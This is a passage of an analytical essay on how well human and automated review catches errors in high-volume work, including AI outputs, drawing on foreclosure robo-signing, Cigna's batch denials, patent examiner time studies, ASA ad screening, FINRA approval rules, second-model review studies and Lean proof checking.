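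The signers found essentially no errors because they weren't looking for any. Lawyers for borrowers exposed the practice by questioning the signers under oath. The companies replied that the borrowers really were behind on their payments. Bank regulators reviewed about 2,800 files in 2011 and found this mostly true, but they also found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead. Judges could not identify those cases from the affidavits, which looked the same as the ones in valid cases.

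The companies bore most of the cost. In 2012, five large mortgage servicers settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion. Few individuals faced criminal charges, although the former president of DocX, which had mass-produced forged mortgage documents, went to prison.

Health insurance provides a more recent example. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to flag claims where the treatment didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

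Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the reviews happened after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. That last point is fair, but a patient whose claim is rejected can still receive the bill.

In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed some of the claims in a proposed class action by patients against Cigna and allowed others to continue. The judge did not decide whether Cigna had wrongly denied the patients' insurance claims.

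Nobody can examine a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so these signatures can't have been a medical check in any ordinary sense. But they let the company present the software's result as a doctor's decision.

### Does the signer only absorb the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this worry. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, despite having had little control over what happened. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators faulted the operators, but an indicator light had misled them about whether a crucial valve was closed.

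The argument, applied to AI, is that a company can save money by automating the work, keep one employee to approve the results faster than anyone could check them, and blame that employee when something goes wrong. The approval would then not help the patient or client, and might hurt them by making an unchecked output look safe.

Whether it is fair to hold a signer responsible for a faulty AI output depends on whether the signer had a real chance to find the fault and stop the output. Most of the sanctioned lawyers did, because they could have looked up the cases before filing, so holding them responsible seems fair.

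A recent Delaware case is closer to Elish's description. A judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. One was the local counsel, who had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A court can consider how much control the signer had, but only if it finds out how the work was done.

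In the mortgage and Cigna cases, the signers had little time per document, but their employers faced most of the legal pressure. This was partly because lawyers and journalists had obtained figures on how fast the signers worked. Without those figures, each wrong affidavit or denial might have looked like one person's mistake.

Defenders of personal liability reply that people check more carefully when they will suffer for their mistakes. This is plausible, and the database is not evidence against it, because the database contains only failures. Many lawyers may look up every citation because they have read about *Mata*.

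But the incentive weakens as AI improves. Suppose checking a brief's citations costs a lawyer $150 of time and the penalty for filing a fake one is $3,000. A lawyer who cared only about money would check if the chance of a penalty for an unchecked brief were above 5%. If a better model cut that chance to 0.5%, the penalty would have to rise to $30,000 to have the same effect. Naito cites work by Bastani and Cachon that similarly concludes that it becomes more expensive to keep an AI's supervisors vigilant as the AI becomes more accurate. Real lawyers also have reasons to check besides the fine, because they care about their clients and reputations.

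Liability can also encourage people to hide a mistake after they find it, as some of the sanctioned lawyers seem to have done. Courts have responded by being more lenient with those who admit their mistakes quickly.

Personal liability is therefore most likely to improve checks where the signer can easily find a fault and someone else will probably notice if they miss it. An invented case in a court filing meets both conditions, but a question missing from a message to a patient is hard to spot and unlikely to be noticed by anyone else. Where an employer decides how many items each person must sign, penalising the signer doesn't give them more time to read, so it makes more sense to penalise the employer.

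## The arithmetic of review capacity and missed errors

An employer who decides how many outputs each person must sign also decides, usually without doing the sum, how many errors will get through. Let *V* be the number of outputs in a period and *L* the hours it takes to check one properly. With *C* reviewer hours available, reviewers can check everything properly only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

If each output has a probability *p* of containing an error, and reviewers catch a share *d* of the errors, the number they miss is

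*V* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose a company sends 20,000 AI-drafted messages a year and 2% of them, or 400, contain an error. Reviewers who catch 70% of the faulty messages stop 280 and miss 120. At five minutes a message, reviewing all of them takes about 1,670 hours, roughly one full-time job. The company then switches to a model that makes half as many errors per message, and triples the number of messages.

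| | Outputs | *p* | Faulty outputs | *d* | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20,000 | 2% | 400 | 70% | 280 | 120 |
| Three times the volume, half the error rate | 60,000 | 1% | 600 | 70% | 420 | 180 |
| The same, with weaker checks | 60,000 | 1% | 600 | 50% | 300 | 300 |

If the company hires nobody, it will probably end up closer to the last row than the middle one, because 60,000 five-minute checks take 5,000 hours. People also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

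Between the first row and the last, the number of errors caught rises only from 280 to 300, while the number missed rises from 120 to 300. Managers normally see only the errors that reviewers catch, so a manager reading the log would have little reason to worry.

With only the original 1,670 hours, the reviewers could check a third of the messages properly or spend 100 seconds on each. Checking a third would catch 140 of the 600 errors, or 23%, so skimming everything is better if it catches more than that. Skimming might catch more than 23% of wrong names and dates, but probably not of missing warnings.

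People aren't always worse off when reviewers miss more errors. In the middle row, the share of messages containing a missed error falls from 0.6% to 0.3%, so each recipient is safer. Naito, who uses both formulas in an argument about the limits of human review, replies that what matters in high-stakes fields is the total number of serious failures. That makes sense for an agency that must keep dangerous products off the market, but less so for a clinic if the extra 40,000 messages go to patients who would otherwise have had no answer.

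### When the load keeps growing

Naito's main result is that the load on reviewers, *V* × *L*, eventually exceeds capacity if it grows by a fixed percentage each year while the institution adds the same number of reviewer hours each year. This happens however much spare capacity there was at the start.

The simplest version assumes that capacity doesn't grow at all. If an institution starts with *s* times the hours it needs and the load grows at a yearly rate *g*, the time until it runs out is

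*t* = ln *s* / ln(1 + *g*)

If the review load grows 30% a year, doubling capacity delays the point at which the load exceeds it by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. A second doubling adds another 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load adds only 11.4 years. Slowing growth helps more, because cutting the rate from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the remaining time.

Steady hiring delays the shortage further. An institution that starts with twice the review hours it needs runs short after about 3.9 years instead of 2.6 if it adds a tenth of its original hours each year.

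Naito limits the argument to fields where errors can do severe or irreversible harm, no mechanical check can establish whether an output is correct, and a person or organisation has to answer for errors. The field must also let anyone submit material, so the reviewers don't control the volume. Reviews of patent applications, court filings and academic papers fit. Diagnosis by a hospital's own staff doesn't, because the hospital controls its caseload.

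Many uses of AI meet only some of these conditions. A company that runs its own AI agents can decide to run fewer. Software can check whether a cited case exists. A clinic's inbox is closer to Naito's description, since patients can write as often as they like. Their messages increased by about 20% a year on average between 2020 and 2025.

Naito describes the capacity formula as an "uncalibrated hypothesis", meaning nobody has fitted it to an institution's records. The evidence for sustained growth is also thin. Naito cites a study in which scientists who adopted language models produced between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received about 2.7 times as many applications as in the previous month, which the trade press linked to AI drafting. Both increases could be single jumps, which an institution can handle by hiring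 once. Growth of 30% a year would multiply the load by 190 over 20 years, but fees or a shortage of readers would probably slow growth before then.

Naito also simulated institutions that started with two to ten times the capacity they needed and relied only on adding reviewers. They typically ran out of capacity in the fifth year. That result depends heavily on the assumption that each item takes 10% to 40% longer to review every year, and Naito acknowledges that there is no direct evidence for this.

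### Better models, AI checkers and more reviewers

Naito answers the objection that AI will make fewer errors by arguing that *p* will not reach zero and that better models encourage people to produce more. Both points are reasonable, but they don't show that missed errors will increase. If volume triples and *d* stays the same, missed errors fall as long as *p* falls by more than two-thirds. If *d* also drops from 70% to 50%, *p* has to fall by more than four-fifths, from 2% to below 0.4%. That may already be happening with invented court citations, given the recent decline in Charlotin's database.

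Naito adds that accuracy doesn't reduce the work that follows a review, such as revising a treatment plan. The same doctors often have to do both, so the follow-up work can use up their time. But revising the plan is also part of treating the patient, and it seems odd to count all of it as time spent supervising the AI.

An organisation that uses AI to check AI outputs for errors can verify the checker without verifying every verdict. It can test the checker on planted errors, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. But if the law or a client expects a named person to have examined each output, Naito is right that an AI check can't replace that examination.

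*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) is more hopeful about AI checkers. Its model of peer review has nearly the same constraint as Naito's. It defines verification pressure as the work of checking all the claims divided by the capacity to check them. At a pressure of 3, reviewers can verify only a third of the claims and must judge the rest by signals that are easier to assess, such as how technical a paper looks. The paper recommends that AI run the checks itself and produce evidence that a person can inspect. It warns against training AI to imitate reviewers' scores, because that would produce more verdicts without more verification.

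In their model, when checks become scarce, authors also gain less from being right and more from looking right, so a rational author puts less effort into accuracy. The simple formula leaves out this effect, which would raise *p* just as reviewers fall behind. The model assumes that authors respond only to rewards, which is too cynical about most researchers, but the same pressure could affect anyone who prepares AI drafts for someone else to check.

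Hiring more reviewers works if their number can grow as fast as the load. Naito also proves that if capacity compounds, the load overtakes it only by growing faster. If the load grows 30% a year, an institution would need 3.7 times as many reviewer hours after five years. A business that charges for each output could pay for this by including review in the price, if it could find and train the people. Courts and scientific journals have no such automatic source of money, and volunteers do much of the reviewing for journals.

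### When a check is worth its cost

Even with enough reviewers, a check may cost more than it saves. If an error that gets through does harm *H*, reviewing an output is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *H* > cost of the review

If a fairly long check costs $50, *d* is 70%, and each error does $10,000 of harm, the check pays when *p* is above 50 / (0.7 × 10,000), or about 0.7%. If reviewers catch only a third of the errors, as the doctors did in the simulated inbox, the threshold rises to 1.5%. False alarms raise it further because someone has to spend time on them.

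At these prices, the review in the table's first row costs $1 million and prevents $2.8 million of harm. In the last row it costs $3 million and prevents $3 million, so the company breaks even. The 300 missed errors do another $3 million of harm.

Factories have used a similar rule for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming divided the cost of inspecting a part by the cost of repairing the finished product if a defective part got into it. If the share of defective parts is below this ratio, the factory should inspect no parts, and if it is above, the factory should inspect every part. This is the formula above with a *d* of 100%.

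SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats two examples from Deming's *Out of the Crisis*. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit, and a defective one cost $30 to repair later, so testing every circuit would save money only if more than 1% were defective. Only 0.015% were, but the company tested them all and wasted $17.76 on every television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the threshold was 0.05%. Mistakes occurred in 0.1% of transactions, so it made sense to check every one.

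The rule leads to checking either every item or none because it treats all items as alike. If one check saves more than it costs, so does the next. An organisation that can tell which outputs are riskier can do better by checking those.

Deming's rule also requires a stable process. A factory that stops routine inspection must still inspect enough parts to know whether the supplier's defect rate has changed. AI models keep changing, so last month's estimate of *p* may no longer apply. Baudin (2017) advises manufacturers to inspect everything from a new or untrusted supplier until the situation improves. An organisation could treat each new model version the same way.

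A process may never improve enough for full inspection to stop. Papadakis, an inspection specialist, analysed several manufacturing cases in which this improvement was the goal, and in some of them full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

### Uncertain or catastrophic harm

The television maker tested each set before it left the factory, so a bad circuit cost a known amount to repair. But a patient may act on a wrong message before anyone checks it, and the harm can range from a wasted phone call to death.

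Suppose that 99% of errors do $1,000 of harm and 1% do $1 million. The average harm is about $11,000, so a $50 check with a *d* of 70% pays for itself when *p* is above about 0.65%. But an organisation that examined 50 past errors would have a 60% chance of finding no $1 million errors. It would then estimate the average harm at $1,000 and the threshold at 7%, and could stop checking outputs with a 2% error rate even though the checks were well worth their cost.

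The average *d* can also mislead. If reviewers catch 70% of the minor errors but only 20% of the million-dollar ones, the threshold rises from 0.65% to about 1.9%. Such a gap could exist in some settings, since most of the doctors given the simulated inbox missed the child's diabetic emergency. An organisation should therefore measure *d* separately for the errors it fears most.

With harm of $10 million per error, the check pays for itself even if only one output in 140,000 is faulty. This is a strong reason to review everything, but the review may still miss too many errors. Reviewers at the start of the example missed 120 errors a year, which at $10 million each would do $1.2 billion of harm. The company would have to find a much better check or stop using AI for these messages.

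The organisation that pays for the review may also bear little of the harm. If it expects to pay only a tenth of the $10,000, checking saves it money only when *p* is above about 7%, ten times the threshold for society. Fines and lawsuits can narrow this gap if someone discovers the error.

### What a second reviewer adds

If one reviewer misses 30% of errors, a second with the same *d* could cut the misses to 9%, because 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the original example, 36 errors would get through instead of 120. This assumes that their misses are independent, so the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error.

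Even then, the second check is worth less than the first, because fewer errors remain to be found. In the example, the first check prevents an average of $140 of harm per output and the second only $42, which is less than its $50 cost. The second check is worth its cost only if *p* is above about 2.4%.

Reviewers often share blind spots. Suppose that 80 of the 400 errors are impossible to spot from the material that both reviewers have. Each reviewer still catches 280 errors, or 87.5% of the other 320. Together they miss 5 of those 320 and all of the 80, so 85 errors, or 21%, get through. The second reviewer catches 35 errors that the first missed, compared with 84 if their misses were independent across all 400. A third reviewer would catch about four more, and adding further reviewers with the same material could not bring the total below 80.

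A second fact-checker at Der Spiegel, for example, would have had only the same notes from Relotius. An organisation that pays for two reviews therefore gains more if the second reviewer has different information or training and doesn't see the first one's verdict. Reviewers' misses are most likely to be independent when they come from lapses of attention, such as a tired reader overlooking a typo.

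To measure this, an organisation needs outputs with known errors and two people who check them separately. Ordinary work supplies too few faulty outputs. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a natural sample of 100 items with a 2% defect rate contains about two defects, so missing one moves the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Estimating a *d* of 70% to within about nine or ten points takes roughly 84 faulty outputs, or 4,200 ordinary ones at that defect rate. Measuring how far two reviewers' misses overlap takes more faulty outputs, because only the errors that at least one reviewer missed provide information about the overlap.

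### Patent examiners who got less time

The examples so far assume that *d* falls when reviewers have less time. The United States Patent and Trademark Office provides unusually good evidence for testing this. An examiner there spends an average of 19 hours on an application, searching for earlier inventions and deciding whether the new one deserves a patent. The law presumes that it does, so an examiner who can't find and explain a reason to reject the application must grant the patent. Examiners with too little time should therefore approve some applications they would otherwise have rejected.

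Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used the fact that examiners get less time per application when they are promoted. Each step up the pay scale cuts the hours by roughly 10% to 15%. An examiner at grade 7 gets 45.1 hours for an application about artificial intelligence, while one at grade 14 gets 23.4. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a group of eight to fifteen examiners, so senior examiners shouldn't get systematically better inventions.

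The researchers collected about 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012. They followed the same examiners through their promotions, which matters because differences between senior and junior examiners could simply reflect who stays in the job.

| Change from grade 7 to grade 14 | Basic estimate | After separating out years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applications granted | +18.6 points | +10.3 points |
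| Share of rejections based on obviousness | −5.0 points | −4.6 points |
| Share of cited earlier work that the examiner supplied | −5.1 points | −2.0 points |

Rejecting an invention as obvious takes especially long, because the examiner has to piece together several earlier sources, so we would expect these rejections to decline when examiners are short of time. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had the hours given to grade 7, the office would grant about 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

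Promotion to the higher grades also lets examiners sign decisions without a supervisor's approval, so they might grant more patents because nobody is checking them. But grants also rose after earlier promotions that didn't formally change supervision. And among examiners who stayed at a grade for several years, the grant rate eventually fell, although their supervisors had no obvious reason to become stricter. The researchers acknowledge they can't rule out that supervisors informally relaxed their checks with each promotion.

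Examiners with more time might reject good inventions, so a higher grant rate doesn't necessarily mean a higher error rate. The researchers looked at about 172,000 American patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the offices spend more on each application and use similar standards. Patents from grade 14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to win approval from both foreign offices than patents from grade 7 examiners. This suggests that the extra patents were weaker than average, though a foreign rejection doesn't prove that an American patent is invalid.

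The foreign decisions also show why independence is hard to test without known errors. Europe granted 60.4% of these patents and Japan 63.7%. If the decisions had been independent, about 38% of the patents would have been granted in both places, but 44.2% were. The two offices may have shared blind spots, or both may have recognised the better inventions.

Giving patent examiners more time is worthwhile only if it saves at least as much as it costs. According to a summary on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the law professor Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that light examination was rational because people license or litigate only a minority of patents, so close scrutiny could wait for those that turn out to be valuable. Lemley had to guess some of the numbers. For example, he assumed that doubling examination time would cut the number of patents by 10%.

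Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, put the reduction at 27%. They estimated that doubling examiners' time would take 7.7 million extra hours and cost $660 million a year. It would save $603 million in court cases and formal challenges, and $301 million in attorneys' fees because examiners and applicants would exchange fewer rounds of letters. The total saving, $904 million, exceeds the cost only because it includes the attorneys' fees. The calculation leaves out some probable benefits, such as lower prices and fewer obstacles for later inventors, so the case for more time may be stronger than these figures suggest.

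Lemley's argument depends on a later check. A competitor who stands to lose money from a bad patent can challenge it, often years after the examiner approved it, but a patient who receives a wrong message may not know it is wrong.

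## Ways of checking less than everything

A film producer buys insurance for one film, but a newspaper that publishes hundreds of articles a week can't apply for cover for each one. Newspapers and broadcasters usually buy a blanket policy instead, which covers everything they publish during a set period, typically a year. The underwriter never sees most of that material, and much of it doesn't exist when the policy begins.

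The underwriter therefore assesses the organisation. Application forms typically ask what kind of journalism it does, how large its audience is and how often people have sued or threatened to sue it. They also ask which stories a lawyer reads before publication, whether staff get training in libel and privacy law, and how editors handle complaints and corrections. Corrections matter partly because, in many American states, a publisher that promptly corrects a false statement can owe less in damages. The newspaper still has a reason to be careful, because it pays the first part of any claim itself and a bad record can raise its next premium.

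A newspaper with a blanket policy still clears some articles one by one. Its lawyer will probably read an investigation into a named businessman but not the weather forecast. The danger is that a harmful item won't seem risky enough to send to the lawyer. At CNN, for example, much of the damage came from the words in a banner, which had received less scrutiny than the story.

### Acting on complaints

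Video platforms receive far too much material for people to make even this kind of selection by hand. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform generally doesn't owe damages for its users' copyright infringement if it meets certain conditions. One is that it promptly removes material when the copyright owner sends a valid notice. The uploader can object with a counter-notice. The platform doesn't have to decide who is right, and it normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court.

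This procedure, known as notice-and-takedown, leaves the search to the people with the most reason to look. It works reasonably well for a photographer, who can recognise a stolen picture, but it would work badly for a patient given wrong advice, who may not recognise the mistake and may already have acted on it. People can also send notices to suppress lawful criticism, and the uploader then has to contest them.

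Some platforms also search for copies themselves. YouTube's Content ID compares each upload with reference files that copyright owners have supplied. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, collect its advertising revenue or track how many people watch it. The software can't match a song that nobody has supplied or determine whether a documentary's use of a clip is fair. YouTube reported that in the first half of 2021, uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of the claims but won about 60% of those disputes. Many uploaders may not have thought an objection worth the trouble, so the low dispute rate doesn't prove that the other claims were right.

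Matching is little help against defamation. A false statement about someone may be entirely new, so there is nothing to compare it with.

### Screening advertisements with AI

Online advertisers in Britain don't need anything like Clearcast's approval before an ad runs. The advertising regulator, the ASA, therefore uses software to look for ads that break the rules, and its experts review the ones the software flags. The system scanned nearly 60 million ads in 2025, according to the ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*. (CAP, the Committees of Advertising Practice, writes the advertising codes.)

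The system had scanned 28 million ads the year before, according to the ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2024*. But the number of ads that the two bodies got amended or withdrawn fell from 33,903 to 22,383. Most of the ads in the 2024 total were for prescription-only medicines, so the choice of subject probably affects the result more than the number of ads scanned. One monthly check of about 140,000 airline ads found five that broke the rules. However, the system led to more formal rulings, rising from 41 in 2024 to 68 in 2025, or 23% of that year's total, according to The Media Leader's *ASA’s AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year*.

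The ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025) gives a rare estimate of how much such a system misses. The ASA collected nearly 6,000 ads for alcohol and related products and gave a language model the alcohol rules, examples from past rulings and the principles its experts use. The experts reviewed every ad the model flagged and a sample of the rest. They estimated that about 40% of the flags were right and that the model had caught about 65% of the problem ads.

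At those rates, for every 100 problem ads, the experts would see 65, along with about 98 acceptable ads, and would not see the other 35. The ASA could estimate how many problem ads the software missed only because it also checked some of the unflagged ads. An organisation that checks only flagged items learns how often its software raises false alarms, but not how many problems the software misses.

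Screening can also make the experts' task easier, because people miss a smaller share of faults when faults are common. About 4% of all the alcohol ads were clearly or possibly in breach, compared with about 40% of the flagged ads, so an expert may do better with the flagged ads than with the whole collection.

The model did best on definite rules. Ads for alcohol-free drinks must prominently state the drink's alcohol content. About 48% of those in the trial had potential problems, almost all because this information was missing or unclear. Human reviewers often overlook omissions, but software can check every ad against a list of required statements. The model had more trouble with subjective questions, such as whether an ad implied that drinking leads to social success.

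An organisation can reduce misses by setting the software to flag more. For the ASA's *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026), a model picked out ads showing people who might be under 30, and experts then judged whether they were, or seemed to be, under 25. The five-year margin gave the experts more ads to review but made it less likely that the model would miss a 24-year-old who looked 28.

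### Prior approval for some financial communications

American stockbrokers combine prior approval with general supervision. Their industry regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), sets different rules for written material depending on who receives it. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* defines a "retail communication" as one that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A principal, a qualified supervisor registered with FINRA, must normally approve a retail communication before the firm uses it, and the firm must record the principal's name and the date of approval.

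Firms have more freedom with letters to 25 or fewer retail investors and with material for institutions such as insurance companies. A firm that doesn't review all its institutional material before use must train staff in its procedures, keep records of the training and check that they follow the procedures. The rule also exempts some retail communications from prior approval, including posts in interactive online forums.

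Scrutiny also depends on a firm's record. For its first year, a new firm must send its widely published retail communications to FINRA at least 10 business days before using them. FINRA can impose the same requirement on an established firm that has broken the standards.

In *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (9 July 2026), FINRA proposed to end the general requirement for prior approval. Each firm would write its own procedures for deciding which retail communications a principal must approve first, based on factors such as the complexity of the product, the experience of whoever prepared the material and any past problems. FINRA's reasons include the speed and volume of AI-generated communications and the difficulty firms have in telling whether a social media post counts as interactive.

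The consultation closed on 11 September. At the start of December, FINRA's *Notices* listed no adopted version of the change, so the requirement for prior approval still applied. They did include a separate amendment to Rule 2210, on performance projections, which takes effect on 1 February 2027.

The proposal also contains some of the best evidence on how many faults remain after a qualified person approves something. Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, and a principal must approve each one before the firm files it. FINRA's staff then review every filing.

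| Communications filed, 2023–2025 | Number | Noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| After first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| Before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| Of these, from firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |

Principals had therefore approved roughly 18,000 communications that FINRA found noncompliant. Some of the violations were only technical, and firms file particular categories of material rather than a random sample. Even so, the rates are hundreds of times higher than the 0.04% of approved British television ads that led to an upheld ruling in 2024. Much of the difference probably arises because FINRA's staff examine every filing, while the ASA learns of most faulty television ads from complaints.

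These figures don't give the principals' detection rate, *d*, because nobody counted the faulty drafts they stopped. The figures therefore can't settle whether the proposal is a good idea. A supporter could argue that a check is a poor use of a supervisor's time if one in ten of the items that pass it is still faulty. An opponent could reply that the rate might be much higher without the check.

Although FINRA proposes to relax some requirements, it wants new firms' year of advance filing to begin with their first filing, so that the firms with the worst record get a full year of scrutiny. New firms often start filing late, and about 60% of the first-year filings came at least 91 business days after the firm joined.

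A later review is also a weaker safeguard than prior approval. In 2025, FINRA's staff took an average of 15 business days to review material that was already in use, and investors could have acted on a misleading claim in the meantime.

### Reviewing only the uncertain answers

An organisation that wants people to check only some AI outputs needs a way to choose them. The AI tool could attach a confidence level to each answer to guide that choice. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested this with four models and six document tasks typical of financial firms, such as extracting fees from a fund's terms and checking names against a list. Each model did the tasks three times in each of three set-ups, and Ahuja scored 5,093 pieces of output.

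| What the tool provided | Share a person had to review | Errors stayed within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 100% | 20 of 20 configurations |
| Answers with sources and confidence levels | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| The same, after checking its own work | 44% | 16 of 20 |

At most 1% of the output was allowed to be wrong after review. Ahuja used half the cases to find the confidence level below which a person should check an answer, then applied that level to the other half. Without confidence levels, the reviewer had no basis for skipping anything. The self-checking version took 2.3 times as long as the plain version and saved the reviewer little extra work. Ahuja concludes that only the self-checking version exceeded the 1% limit, but the difference between 16 and 17 configurations is too small to support that.

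The calculation also assumes that reviewers correct every error in the part they read. The plain tool got 3.8% of its output wrong, so a reviewer who read all of it and caught 70% of the errors would leave about 1.1% wrong, which is over the limit. A reviewer who read only half the output and caught the same share of the errors in that half would probably leave more.

The confidence levels did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation, tools with sources and confidence levels averaged 0.63. When the tools summarised real public filings, the average was 0.52, so a confident error in a summary would be about as likely to escape review as a correct statement.

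This is a small study by an independent researcher, who chose the error limit. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which were cleaner than real ones. The 49% is promising, but a firm would have to repeat the test on its own documents before relying on that figure.

The study also shows that a single successful demonstration is weak evidence that a system is fit for regular use. Of 72 combinations of model, task and set-up, 57 produced a completely correct result at least once, but only 32 met Ahuja's standard for regular use, which included giving the same answer each time.

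### Asking a second model

A second AI model can also review the output. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had probably written the pieces, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these reviews with one by a leading model from another company raised the share to 56.7%.

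The second model may have helped because it had different blind spots, or because it was a better reviewer. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model alone. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original.

The results do suggest that the models overlooked somewhat different errors. The original model and the leading outside model both found about 41% of the errors that either one found. Two separate reviews by the original model had a higher overlap, about 52%. But different AI reviewers are still likely to make some of the same mistakes. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues in which pairs of models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

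Song also found problems in the records and excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them. Current models may do better, but the best pair in the experiment missed more than two-fifths of the errors, so an organisation that used it in place of a human check would need other safeguards for anything serious.

### What happens to rejected work

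A filter can make two mistakes: it can reject good work or pass bad work. The cost of each depends on what happens next.

In mathematical research, an AI system may produce many attempted solutions, of which only a few are valid. If a filter screens them before expert review, an invalid solution that passes takes up the experts' time, but a valid one that is rejected may never be read, and a discovery could be lost. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore fix the share of valid solutions they are willing to lose, then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible.

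If *v* is the share of attempts that are valid, *f* the share of valid ones that the filter wrongly rejects and *r* the share of invalid ones that it correctly rejects, the number of attempts an expert must read for each valid one that survives is

1 + (1 − *v*)(1 − *r*) / (*v*(1 − *f*))

Suppose 2% of the attempts are valid and the filter may lose 5% of those. If it rejects 38% of the invalid attempts, the expert reads about 33 attempts for each valid one. If it rejects 70%, the expert reads about 16.

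These two rejection rates come from one of the tests that Nie and colleagues ran on competition problems. The lower rate is for a standard method, in which a model judges each solution several times and the judgements count as votes. The higher rate is for OSVerify, the researchers' own system. One part of OSVerify searches a solution for possible errors, first as a whole and then in smaller pieces. Another part decides whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to make the solution invalid. This division helps because judging a specific objection is easier than finding one.

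Across the tests, OSVerify sent experts 46% fewer invalid solutions than the voting methods did, or 57% fewer after the researchers trained the part that judges errors. The researchers used fairly weak models to imitate problems too hard for AI to solve reliably. But they chose the rejection thresholds using problems whose answers they knew. A research group with new problems would have to estimate the threshold from a small sample and might lose more valid solutions than it intended. On one set of competition problems, when the researchers allowed no valid solution to be lost, the untrained version of OSVerify rejected 72% of the invalid solutions with one model but none with another.

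A clinic that used a filter to decide which AI-drafted messages could go out without a doctor's review would have the opposite priorities. A doctor would need only a minute to read a good draft that the filter held back, but a bad draft that passed would go to the patient, so the clinic should accept many false alarms to avoid a few misses. The same applies to Anthropic's automated approval check for coding agents, because a command that passes runs immediately. A filter that works well for mathematicians could be dangerous in either setting unless its threshold were changed.

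### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematicians can leave part of the checking entirely to a computer. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, the Xena Project (November 2026) reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

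Lean is a proof checker. An author, human or AI, writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a precise language, and the program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. It checks the ten-thousandth step as strictly as the first. If a proof depends on a step with the wrong sign, Lean rejects it, so nobody needs to reread the proof to find out whether it is valid.

A person still has to check that the theorem in the code is the one the paper claims to prove. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an author's code mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. The statement in the code is then trivial to prove, because every even number is 1 plus another odd number, and Lean will correctly accept the proof. A mathematician who read the definition would see the mistake at once.

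Some of these traps are less obvious. Lean's standard library defines division by zero as zero, so a formal statement can mean something slightly different from the sentence in the paper. The code might also prove only one step of the argument, or rest on an assumption that the author added. Lean can list the assumptions, but someone has to decide whether they are acceptable.

Ahuja ran into a similar problem when one of the answers in the marking key was wrong. The scoring software marked two models down for correct answers and gave full marks to a third that had the same wrong answer as the key. Every automated check passed, and Ahuja found the mistake only because the results looked implausible.

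When a proof comes with formal code that a proof checker can verify, reviewers can check just the statement and its definitions, which usually takes far less time than checking a long proof. More than half of OpenAI's manuscripts came without such code, so mathematicians have to read those proofs or rely on other tools. Nie and colleagues used OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in all of them. A mistake doesn't necessarily make the main result false, and an expert may have to decide how much it matters. Experts must also judge whether a result is new and interesting, which no proof checker can do.

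Few other AI outputs have a checker like Lean. Software can confirm that a cited case exists or that a payment matches an invoice, but nobody can specify precisely in advance everything that makes a reply to a patient safe.

### What each option can miss

| Option | What people still check | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers by stakes | Outputs in the high-risk tier | A serious fault in an output that somebody classed as routine |
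| Random samples | A small share of the outputs, chosen by chance | Almost every fault outside the sample |
| Machine screening | The outputs that the software flags | Faults that the software doesn't recognise |
| Approval of plans | The plan, before work starts | Faults that arise while the agent carries out the plan |
| Formal checks | Whether the formal statement means what it should | A valid proof of the wrong statement |
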